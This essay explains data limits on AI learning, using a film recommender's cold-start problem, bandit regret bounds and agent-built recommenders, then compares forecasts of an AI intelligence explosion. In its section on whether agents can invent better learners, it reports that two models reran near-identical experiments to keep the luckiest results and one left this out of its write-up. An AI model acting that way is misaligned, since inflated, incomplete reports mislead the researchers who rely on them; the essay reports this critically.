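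Davidson thinks AI companies are better placed than evolution was, because they can aim for transfer to new tasks and measure it. They could develop an algorithm on digital tasks such as coding and mathematics, then test whether it also learns World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and a government's ancient IT system. If it does, it will probably also handle the step to physical work. He isn't sure that training from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, or even how much its efficiency has improved so far. He has more confidence in a combination of in-context learning, synthetic data and methods nobody has found yet.

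Reed had raised the main difficulty four months earlier. To find out which of two learning algorithms is better, researchers have to test both on a set of problems. Evolution had a whole planet of suitable problems, but Reed doubts that AI systems confined to a data centre would have a suitable set.

Wolpert's theorem supports Reed in principle, since no algorithm is better than another across all possible worlds. But the problems people care about have much in common, as Goldblum and colleagues found when networks designed for photographs learned from tables about airline delays. The researchers therefore need only a varied sample of real problems. Davidson assumes they will have some real tasks for checking, and AI companies already have plenty.

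Research on recommendation suggests that a modest sample can teach a learner a lot, but not everything it needs. Matrix factorization did well on the one company's ratings that researchers received for the Netflix Prize, and it spread to shops and music services. On Amazon's much sparser ratings, however, it did no better than comparing titles, and on games it did far worse. Engineers who had tested it only on Netflix's ratings would have had little warning of this.

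### Fewer observations and none

Reed's other objection is that greater efficiency is useless where there are no relevant data, and this would apply even to a perfect algorithm. Reed thinks most work lacks such data because, while programmers leave behind the code itself, people who negotiate or run companies mostly leave descriptions and advice. Training on those is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

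Descriptions of a task can be useful to a learner. Game commentary contains moves and judgments about them, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 72% of Upworthy's winning headlines without any training on that task. For most work, the relevant data are sparse and indirect, and a more efficient learner would learn more from them.

Before a service has observed a person, however, it may have no information about their taste. Even if the film service had a learner a million times as efficient as Netflix's, it would show the horror fan and the horror hater the same page on opening night, because neither would have done anything yet. It could start to tell them apart as soon as one of them clicked on a film.

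## Can an AI system build the recommender and gather the data itself?

An AI agent is a model that can write and run code, look at the results and decide what to do next. If we read the question as allowing the system to gather its own data, an agent can build the film service's recommender and then arrange to learn from the people who use it, rather than leaving that first click to chance.

On the first day, the AI system would write the program, perhaps using matrix factorization or one of its successors, and start logging every film each subscriber is shown and how they respond. The log has to include the films they ignore, because a film with no plays may never have been shown to anyone. There are no ratings to fit yet, so the system would rank the catalogue by general knowledge, which beats chance but falls well short of a trained recommender.

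When the horror fan signs up, the agent asks her a few questions. The most useful are those that bear on her taste in films and whose answers it can't already guess. If 95% of people like *Titanic*, asking about it yields 0.29 bits of information on average, whereas a question about horror might split people evenly and so yield one bit. Her first page should then be varied. Ten horror films would show which horror film she prefers, but a mixture might also reveal a liking for documentaries that she didn't think to mention. After each play, the agent updates its estimates and changes the page.

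### Exploring, exploiting and regret

Each time, the agent can exploit what it knows by showing the film that looks best so far, or explore by showing one it is unsure about, at the risk that she won't like it. It sees only her responses to the films it shows, so if it wrongly ranks a film low and never shows it, it won't discover the mistake.

Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. They measure how well a learner handles it by its regret:

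regret = sum over all rounds of (reward from the best option − reward from the option chosen)

Suppose that in each round the service puts one film at the top of one newcomer's page and gets a reward of 1 if she plays it. If 30% of newcomers would play the best film and 10% would play the film shown, showing it 100 times adds 20 plays to the expected regret.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to keep regret low. The learner shows each film with the probability that it is the best one, given everything seen so far. It does this by drawing a random play rate for each film from its current beliefs and showing the film with the highest draw. Suppose newcomers have played film A in 30 of 100 showings and film B in none of four, and the learner began by treating all play rates as equally likely. It will then show B about 17% of the time, since four showings without a play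 are weak evidence. If B reaches 20 showings without a play, that falls to about one time in a thousand, so the learner explores B less as evidence accumulates, without a preset stopping point.

### How much a good guess is worth

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved a limit on the method's regret that depends on what the learner knows at the start:

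expected regret ≤ √(K/2 × H × T)

K is the number of films, T is the number of rounds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. H is the entropy of the learner's beliefs about which film is best, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The proof uses the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy define as the square of a round's expected regret divided by the information the round provides about which film is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret per bit of information. For Thompson sampling, the ratio never exceeds K/2, which is 50 with 100 films. A round that is expected to lose 0.2 plays must therefore yield at least 0.2² ÷ 50 = 0.0008 nats. A learner with no idea which film is best starts with 4.6 nats of uncertainty, so on average it can have at most about 5,800 rounds with that much expected regret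 before it knows which film is best.

Russo and Van Roy also treat a linear model, in which each film has a known list of d numbers and its expected reward is the match between them and a second, unknown list. This is the case from matrix factorization where the service knows the films' numbers but not the newcomer's. Here d replaces K in the formula, because each play also says something about films that the learner hasn't shown. For 100 films and 10,000 rounds, the limits are:

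| Initial knowledge of which film is best | Each film learned separately | 20 known features per film |
|---|---|---|
| None (H = 4.6) | 1,517 | 679 |
| Good (H = 1) | 707 | 316 |
| Certain and correct (H = 0) | 0 | 0 |

An entropy of 1 is about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely films. General knowledge could help by narrowing down the likely favourites and by describing the films well enough to supply the features.

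Ten thousand rounds make sense for a slot that every newcomer sees, but one newcomer might make 50 choices in her first few months. With T = 50, the first figure in the table becomes 107, which is useless because nobody can lose more than 50 plays in 50 rounds. Knowing the features lowers it to 48, and also knowing the likely favourites lowers it to 22. The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative for an individual unless the learner starts with a lot of knowledge.

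These are upper bounds, and the actual regret may be far smaller. If all 100 films are equally good, regret is zero whatever the learner does. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depends on the prior, so prior knowledge that halves the upper bound won't necessarily halve the regret.

They also average the regret over possible worlds, weighted by the learner's own prior, so the formula does not protect against a prior that is confidently wrong. Suppose the learner is certain that film A is the best, and 30% of newcomers play it, when 50% would have played film B. H is zero and the formula puts expected regret at zero, but Thompson sampling never tries a film that has no chance of being best under the prior. It shows A forever and loses 0.2 plays a round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the limit for a learner with no prior knowledge. If it gave B a one-in-a-thousand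 chance of being best, it would typically need about a thousand rounds to try B once, unless A's results changed its beliefs sooner. A language model could easily make this kind of mistake by assuming that the most written-about film will be the most watched on a service whose subscribers came for something else. The agent should therefore spread its initial probabilities more widely than the model's confidence suggests.

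### Starting with a language model's guesses

*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests this kind of head start. The learner adds a language model's predicted rewards to the real ones it observes, much as Ye and colleagues did with headlines, but gives the predictions a weight that depends on how well calibrated they are. On MIND, a news-reading data set, the learner chose among five articles at a time, and adding the predictions cut the learner's regret by 19%.

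That result depended on a prompt written for the task. A generic prompt to imagine what would have happened under other choices increased regret on the news data and on a standard data set about mushrooms. The model's guesses helped when it had relevant information, but made results worse when it could not interpret the data's features well. A reduction of a fifth is useful, but the learner still has to get most of the information it needs from readers.

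Starting beliefs can also make a learner more dependable. *ParetoBandit* (2026) studies a learner that decides which language model should answer each query. Starting beliefs drawn from past data reduced its regret mainly in the early phase, and prevented the occasional runs in which a learner without them had more than twice the typical regret. Operators who lacked such data could omit the starting beliefs without losing long-run performance. The study didn't test guessed beliefs, but they should show a similar pattern.

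### Agents as recommender engineers

The day-one walkthrough assumed that an agent can write and maintain the program. Several groups tested this in 2026, all on services or data sets that already had plenty of interaction data.

Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRSE*, gave agents 12 hours to improve a working recommender, with its training data and one powerful graphics processor but no internet access. They tested seven agents, each a different combination of language model and supporting software, on six recommenders. The agents beat the original recommender in 35 of the 42 cases, and the average gain across all 42 was 16.1%. Much of that average came from newer designs whose settings nobody had tuned thoroughly, which improved by 29.2%. The gain was only 3.1% on predicting clicks, a more mature problem, and five of the seven agents made the system worse on a task that combined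 search with recommendation.

Most of the gains came from adjusting settings, changing training schedules and averaging several models. The agents rarely invented a new algorithm, and they did about 13% better when the researchers supplied ideas from recent papers or human experts than when they used their own. This limitation hardly matters for a new film service, because good designs are already published.

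At Google, agents have changed the recommender that YouTube's viewers use. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. A fast agent proposes changes, trains the altered models and scores them on stored data. A slow agent then picks the best for trials on live traffic. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results. One successful change replaced the rule that adjusts the model's numbers during training, and raised a YouTube-wide measure by 0.06%. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the changes that engineers launched by hand in the previous six months. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

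Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the record of past experiments, the agent did far worse, and even slightly worse than a smaller model that had the record. They found that an agent with no history tends to propose generic textbook improvements. So the engineering agent has its own cold-start problem. Textbook improvements would be a good start for the film service's agent, but it would need experiments on the service's subscribers to get much beyond them.

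*AgentX* (2026) reports a three-week trial on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 (2.7%) were good enough to launch. An engineer's ideas succeeded more often (5.1%), but an engineer ran only one or two experiments at a time, while each agent worker ran about 12. The developers estimate that the changes to the main feed raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%.

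Live tests helped the agents improve one of their ideas, which was to promote videos that people go on to share, save or replay. In the first test, watch time rose by an unconvincing 0.021%, and some groups of users spent less time in the app. The evaluating agent concluded that the signal was too noisy because bait-like videos also get shared. The agents added a quality check and adjusted the signal's weight to how active each user was, and the second version raised watch time by 0.071%. An agent could have thought of the quality check in advance, but only the live test showed that the first version needed one.

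*AgentX* describes a separate study of new model designs, which shows that tests on stored data predict live results poorly. Of the 180 designs that ran to completion, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public data. The team tested 22 designs live. Only five did well, and two passed the final review.

*EvoRec* (2026) also raised revenue by 1.85% and clicks by 1.02% in a live test. *RecHarness* (2026) argues that a language model left free to choose what to try next spreads its efforts too widely and wastes expensive trials. It steers the model with a bandit method, which suits the problem because choosing the next experiment also requires balancing exploration and exploitation.

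### Can agents invent a better learner?

Agents have so far been much weaker at research than at engineering. Building a known kind of recommender is engineering, but finding the far more efficient learning algorithm that Forethought hopes for would be research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and asked them to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method, and neither could use the internet.

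Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. In Owen's longer report of the same name (2026), Fable 5's result was 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, although their notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up, so a researcher would have to check everything before using it.

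The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Neither matched the original. Tian and colleagues concluded that their agents were limited by their ideas, but these results suggest that agents can also struggle to carry out a difficult idea. The tasks were quite different, though, and tuning a recommender for 12 hours leaves much more room for mistakes.

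In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research questions with no single score to improve. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about TabPFN, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

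The agents did all the engineering without help, and some of their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, based on results from small or artificial data sets. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the study, and they finished with more than half the budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. According to the researchers' essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, some of them blamed the agents' problems on a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents got stuck on early conclusions and couldn't use feedback.

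OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varies by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. The film service would benefit if an agent invented a better learner, but it can build its recommender without one.

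### Waiting for the subscribers

Even a flawless AI engineer would spend much of its time waiting for data. A click arrives within seconds, but the service mainly needs to know whether a subscriber enjoyed the film and will still be subscribing next year. Wang and colleagues note that YouTube can observe satisfaction only through sparse, noisy signals that take days or weeks to arrive, while training a model takes hours. If the film service gains 1,000 subscribers a day and judges each first page by whether its recipient still subscribes after 90 days, 90,000 people will have received their first pages by the time the first result comes in.

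The agent can act sooner on a proxy, such as whether people watch a film for a long time, but proxies are as easy to exploit here as in programming. A learner rewarded for clicks will end up recommending the film with the most misleading poster, and its regret, measured in clicks, will be low.

It also needs enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference by the usual statistical standard, a test needs roughly:

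people in each group = 16 × (spread between people ÷ difference in averages)²

If the standard deviation of watch time across subscribers is about equal to the average, detecting a 5% improvement takes 6,400 people in each group. Detecting an improvement of 0.06%, like the one at YouTube, takes about 44 million in each. Better statistical methods can reduce these numbers, but a new service will be unable to detect most of the small improvements that large services depend on, however many its agent proposes.

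Large services also have limited room for experiments. On Kuaishou, 65% of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment or part of the system was already using the setting that the agents wanted to change. *AgentX* suggests checking for such conflicts before the agents start proposing ideas. That would reduce wasted effort, but it wouldn't make the settings available any sooner.

The job never finishes, because new films arrive and people's tastes can change within a month. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) extends Russo and Van Roy's approach to cases where the best option keeps changing. It replaces the initial entropy with an entropy rate, which is roughly how uncertain someone who knew all the earlier best options would still be about today's. If that rate stays above zero, the upper bound on regret per round no longer shrinks to zero,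 and the service has to keep exploring.

Subscribers can also limit what the agent learns about them. It could learn a subscriber's tastes faster by reading her messages or tracking her on other sites, but she may reasonably refuse, and in many places the law would require her permission. Even film ratings are sensitive. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a person's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that person's record in the supposedly anonymous Netflix Prize data. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a privacy lawsuit. The European Union now requires the largest online platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't profile the user. A recommender has to treat anyone who chooses that version as a new user, however long they stay.

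## What does the answer imply for forecasts of AI progress?

The film service's agent can write a recommender in a day, but it needs months to find out whether subscribers stay. Forecasters disagree about how much other work is like this. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that AI systems will soon do AI research from end to end. If he is right, those systems will have had a lot of practice at writing code and running experiments, but very little at selling software, running a factory or treating patients. How soon they can do the latter kinds of work depends on how much data they need about it and how long the data take to collect.

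Many forecasts assume that the gap is short. In AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems become far better than the best people at every cognitive task within about a year of automating coding. That year is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware.

### Content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the story about the falling apple, debated a version of this question on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson held that a mind's abilities come mostly from a huge accumulated stock of facts, skills and small tricks. He thought a whole economy builds up such a stock, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the basic design of the mind, mattered most. He argued that human brains are built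 much like those of chimpanzees, yet people went to the Moon, so a small team that found the right design might advance very far very quickly. Language models have since given some support to both views. Their architecture is simple and general, but it produced little of interest until companies trained it on an enormous amount of human writing.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* supported Hanson's view in 2023. A company can move computing power from one task to another, but it can't use knowledge of French literature to design a rocket. The essay therefore predicts that rocket companies will have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips. It also predicts that AI will level off near human ability on many tasks once it has learned what people know, just as a student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks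 will not become superhuman by reading 180 more.

In reply to the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that a smarter designer can choose a design that will work even if some of its assumptions are slightly off, and so needs fewer trials. That seems right for some kinds of engineering, but it helps less when the design has to satisfy a customer, because the designer doesn't choose what the customer wants.

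### Davidson's three phases

In an article for Forethought, Tom Davidson divides the future into three phases and asks what data each might lack. The shortage may be in quantity (too few examples), quality (poor examples of the same skills) or coverage (no examples of some skills). For the film service, filling these gaps would take more ratings, more careful ratings, and ratings of a genre nobody has rated yet.

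| Phase | What happens | Where data may run short |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | AI catches up with people at AI research | Quantity and quality already limit the gains from larger training runs, and examples of good research judgment are scarce |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI improves AI software ever faster | Quality above the human level, and coverage of newly invented techniques |
| Broad deployment | AI learns thousands of other jobs | Coverage of those jobs |

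The explosion begins, on his definition, when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together the two would get much more done than either alone, perhaps ten times as much. Davidson assumes that about half of research progress depends on this kind of labour and the rest on computing power, so ten times the labour gives:

speed-up in software progress = 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

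AI progress overall would go only about twice as fast, because it also depends on hardware, which would not speed up. He calls these numbers very rough.

He doesn't think a shortage of data matters in the second phase. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

### Two brakes on the explosion

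Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, not from the paper that introduced it. When an AI system invents a replacement, there will be one write-up and no tutorials. So AI might match human researchers on existing techniques, then fall behind them again on the new ones it invents. Davidson calls this a paradigm tax. AI companies can help models catch up by having them write the missing tutorials and practice problems, or by improving how they learn, but both take time and computing power.

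One reader of Forethought's newsletter suspects that good research judgment in a changing field has to come from few examples, because the field keeps moving on. If so, an accelerating explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, which is an ability the explosion was supposed to produce. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a similar objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

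Davidson answers that people would keep doing the parts of research that have little data. Without people, he says, AI would get through those parts by constant checking and testing, and make up the lost time elsewhere. That could work, but Epoch AI's test is not encouraging, because the models fell far short of a training method that people had invented.

Progress would also slow when human experts can no longer supply better data. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI companies, told the publication Transformer that its work on one kind of security attack depends on a small number of top specialists. Once AI is better than the specialists, it can't learn much from their demonstrations and has to make better examples itself by thinking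 for longer. Davidson expects this to be slower but possible, because an expert or an AI system can often set a problem and check the answer without being able to solve it.

Davidson argues that both brakes would slow the explosion, but that it would still accelerate. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. To cancel the acceleration, the slowdown factor would have to be four times as large at the second step as at the first. Davidson sees no reason for it to grow, since AI has no human experts to learn from at either step. His argument depends on this assumption, and nobody has measured how the difficulty of making good data changes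 above the human level.

Davidson would be surprised if the two brakes more than doubled the length of the explosion, though he bases this on judgment rather than calculation.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually extend the past rate of improvement in AI software, so they depend on what drove that improvement. Davidson grants that better data may account for a large part of it, in which case the forecasts are too fast if better data become harder to get. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of AI 2027, goes further and treats work on data as the foundation of progress. Its example is the language model Tülu 3, whose developers found that a small set of synthetic examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. They had no procedure for finding such effects and discovered this one by luck.

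Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, instead says that most gains in training text came from learning which text to keep, in remarks quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*. Researchers can study that with computer chips, without new experts. A reader of Interconnects added that the forecasts concern AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy work on data. I find that reply convincing about an intelligence explosion that has already begun, but it doesn't explain how AI first gets good at that work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring how much of the past improvement came from data, which would be more useful than further argument.

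None of this shows that the explosion will happen. Some improvements to AI software work well only in larger training runs, and those runs can't keep growing if the stock of hardware is fixed. Davidson thinks this could very plausibly block an explosion, but classifies it as a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes it as a possible obstacle and the evidence as shaky.

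### A thousand people with cameras

After the explosion, AI companies would have an excellent learner with no experience of most jobs. To get that experience, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras on their heads for four months. Davidson says this would give AI 300 years' worth of experience, and the sum is right:

1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 = 333 years

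These are working years of 2,000 hours each. Someone who works 40 hours a week records about 680 hours in four months, so 1,000 people record 680,000 hours, or 340 working years.

Cost would not be a serious obstacle. Covering 1,000 kinds of job would require recordings from a million people, and paying each person $20,000 would cost $20 billion. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

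But 333 years of recordings in four-month pieces show less about long projects than ten full careers would. If it takes six months to sell software to a large company, none of the recordings contains a whole sale. The learner would see the start of some sales and the end of others, and a good one could piece together much of what happens in between. It would have more trouble learning from a hiring mistake that a manager discovers after two years. The recordings also show only what people chose to do. As with a film that a recommender never shows, they provide no direct evidence of how an untried approach would have worked out.

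Davidson worries more that companies will refuse to share their data. Many of them owe their profits to knowledge that competitors lack, and an AI system trained on it could end up working for those competitors. He thinks AI companies could offer to pay them far more than the knowledge now earns. They could also train a separate system for each company's exclusive use, though it would learn more slowly than one trained on every company's data.

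A footnote to the article shows how sales could still fail. Suppose three firms each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their knowledge to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third firm can then demand the extra $4 that its knowledge would add. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less, so that firm would do better to hold out. Each firm can reason this way, so the deal may collapse even though all three could have gained from it. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

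Employees might also resist, and regulated industries might move slowly. Still, once one company in a competitive industry has let AI do its work, its competitors will find it hard not to do the same. Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

### Reed's forecast

Reed argued in May 2026 that AI cannot master a task without task-specific data, because skill requires practice and practice requires data. For most work, Reed argued, neither better learning nor simulation can supply that data, so AI has to be used in the economy before it can master most of the work done there.

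Reed's evidence includes the uneven abilities of current AI. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law, and they lost at tic-tac-toe. If ability came from one general intelligence that grew with each model, we would expect fewer gaps of this kind. According to the start-up Mechanize, companies fill these gaps by having an engineer find something that a leading model does badly and spend about a week building an environment where it can practise. Reed questions whether fixing weaknesses one by one in this way could lead to superintelligence.

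Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, and there were no online records of programming to learn from, teaching a model to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Reed thinks most other kinds of work already lack such records.

All this describes how companies train models now, whereas Davidson's forecast is about what happens after they find a better way. Patel argued in 2025 that companies don't seem to expect to find one soon, because they wouldn't pay to teach a model spreadsheets in advance if it were about to learn on the job as people do. By June 2026, though, he gave a simpler reason for the spending. Training is wasteful, but a company does it once and then sells the skill in billions of sessions. A company might therefore want the revenue in 2027 even if it expected to have a model that learns much better in 2031.

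Reed's essay gives no number of years. Reed later told Transformer that small delays would drag out the takeoff by several years, and used the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC as an example. In Reed's example, if every employee wore a camera, explained the work aloud and answered the AI's questions, the AI company would first need months of recordings. The first attempt to learn from them would fail, and people would have to work out how to use this new kind of data.

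The example closely resembles Davidson's 1,000 people with cameras. Reed allows that an AI company might build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, but counts this as taking part in the economy. So both agree that somebody has to record real work. Davidson expects one round of recording to be nearly enough, whereas Reed expects several, with mistakes in between.

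### Patel, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Patel has moved some way towards the faster forecasts. In his notes to the August 2026 interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he writes that Greenblatt made a good case for a large speed-up. Greenblatt's median expectation is that AI matching the top human researchers would bring four or five years of AI progress in one year. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031 and to beat people at every job by about 2033, though if he saw the first happen, he would expect the second within about a year.

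Patel asked how AI could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did without data from the world they worked in. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* objects that his question assumes AI can do only what it has seen examples of. Current AI systems learned to do what they do even though nobody had examples of an AI system doing it. The headline tests partly support both views, since Claude Opus 5.5 did well without training on the task, but a tiny model trained on readers' clicks did better.

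Patel (2025) thought there might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without a software explosion, with AI systems learning on the job in thousands of workplaces and pooling what they learned. He didn't expect this pooling to put one company far ahead of the rest. The first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal from their clients, but he doubted that the millionth would learn much that the others hadn't. He also thought it might take another five to ten years of research before AI systems could learn on the job as well as people do.

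Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is often considered an optimist, but he agrees with much of Reed's argument in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace." The essay lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of experiments on living things and a lack of data. Amodei writes that more intelligence may not help where data are missing, and gives the example of physicists who lack a larger particle accelerator. He still expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, mostly by choosing better experiments and inventing better instruments, so that scientists learn more from each year of experiments.

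Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to use electricity well because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. They argue that the later stages have their own speed limits, as the slow arrival of self-driving cars suggests.

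Patel thinks slow adoption doesn't adequately explain AI's limited effect so far. Companies hire new people all the time, and a skilled immigrant can be useful within weeks. An AI system that resembled a human worker would be easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and the company could copy it if it did well. If Patel is right, the slow adoption of electricity is a poor guide to how AI that learns like a person will spread, though it may be a good guide for other AI.

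### Feedback rounds and delays

A small model helps to show where these forecasts differ. Suppose an AI system learns a job in rounds. In each round it tries something, waits for the result and adjusts:

time to competence ≈ number of rounds × delay per round

With more users, the system needs fewer rounds because it can try more things at once. But it still needs at least as many rounds as there are adjustments that must be made in sequence, each depending on how the last one worked.

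Suppose an AI system sells software to large companies, and each sale takes six months. (These figures are invented.) If it needs to see the results of 10,000 attempts and can make 500 at a time, it needs 20 rounds, or ten years. If it can make 5,000 at a time, it needs only two rounds, or one year. But if it has to revise its approach four times and see the result each time, it needs four rounds, or two years, even if it can make 50,000 attempts at a time.

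The same numbers of rounds take very different amounts of time elsewhere:

| Task | Delay per round | 20 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting clicks on films | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Selling software to large companies | 6 months | 10 years | 2 years |
| Finding drugs that slow ageing | 10 years | 200 years | 40 years |

A large film service with a million people on its site at once could complete all the rounds it needs to optimize for clicks in one lunch break. Optimizing to keep subscribers would take longer. Trials of ageing drugs are slower still because people have to grow old first, and Transformer mentions a wait of 60 years to learn which drugs work.

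A better learner can reduce the number of rounds, which Davidson is counting on, and plan better trials, as Amodei expects. But cutting 20 rounds to four saves only about two and a half minutes on clicks and still leaves 40 years for ageing. To reduce the time further, researchers would have to shorten the delay, for example by testing drugs on mice, which live for two or three years, or by measuring changes in the blood that come before disease. A drug that does well on either of these proxies may still fail in people.

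Old records can let an AI system avoid the delay. A software company may have 20 years of emails, call notes and contracts whose results are already known. A system that learns from them doesn't have to repeat the rounds that taught the human sales staff what they know. No such records exist for drugs that slow ageing, because nobody has found one that clearly works in people.

Davidson's guess of one year is about automating work that people already do, while Reed's essay is about superintelligence in every field, including tasks such as curing Alzheimer's disease, where no expert can show the AI how. For ordinary jobs, records and recordings of people's work may well teach AI most of what it needs, and I think Davidson's forecast is more plausible there, provided that the explosion produces the learner he hopes for. For tasks that nobody can do yet, AI has to go through its own rounds of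 trial and error, which can proceed only as fast as real-world results come in.

The model leaves out a lot, including the time that companies take to sign contracts and courts take to settle lawsuits. It also assumes that competence arrives all at once and that the AI finishes each round before starting the next, when it could often overlap them.

### Where the forecasts come apart

The first evidence to watch for is a new learning method's performance on the kind of transfer test Davidson proposes. If he is right, the method should master an unfamiliar accounting program with about as much practice as a new employee needs, before anyone has built a training environment for that program. Reed would expect the method to do well on tests that resemble its training but poorly on the unfamiliar program. Companies could run this experiment long before any explosion, and a clear success would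 be strong evidence against Reed's view.

The forecast also depends on how many attempts each profession takes. If AI companies record 1,000 nurses or sales managers and get a competent system on the first or second try, Reed's estimate of several years falls to roughly Davidson's estimate of one. If each profession takes five or six tries, with months of recording between them, Davidson's estimate is far too short even if the learner is excellent.

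High prices for company data would be only weak evidence for Reed's view over Davidson's. Reed predicts that companies and governments with good records will be in a strong position, and mentions Ukraine, which has been using its war data in this way. But Davidson also expects AI companies to pay a lot for private data, because a better learner would get more out of it. It would be stronger evidence for Reed's view if AI companies bought or started ordinary businesses, in one industry after another, to learn from running them. Reed thinks this may be their best strategy, whereas on Davidson's view they would seldom need to.

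Both sides accept that superintelligence is possible, that it needs methods nobody has found yet, and that AI will need at least some real-world data. They also agree that some experiments will take years however clever the experimenter is. Transformer describes the dispute as mostly about timing, with one side expecting the world to start changing within months of AI taking over its own development and the other expecting it to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more. Reed thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years.

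A few years could matter a great deal to governments. Many current policy proposals concern what AI companies do with their models internally before release. Reed thinks this focus may be misplaced, because the important progress would happen in public, among customers. Davidson forecasts that it would happen inside a few data centres, and that most people would have about a year between the end of the explosion and the automation of their jobs.
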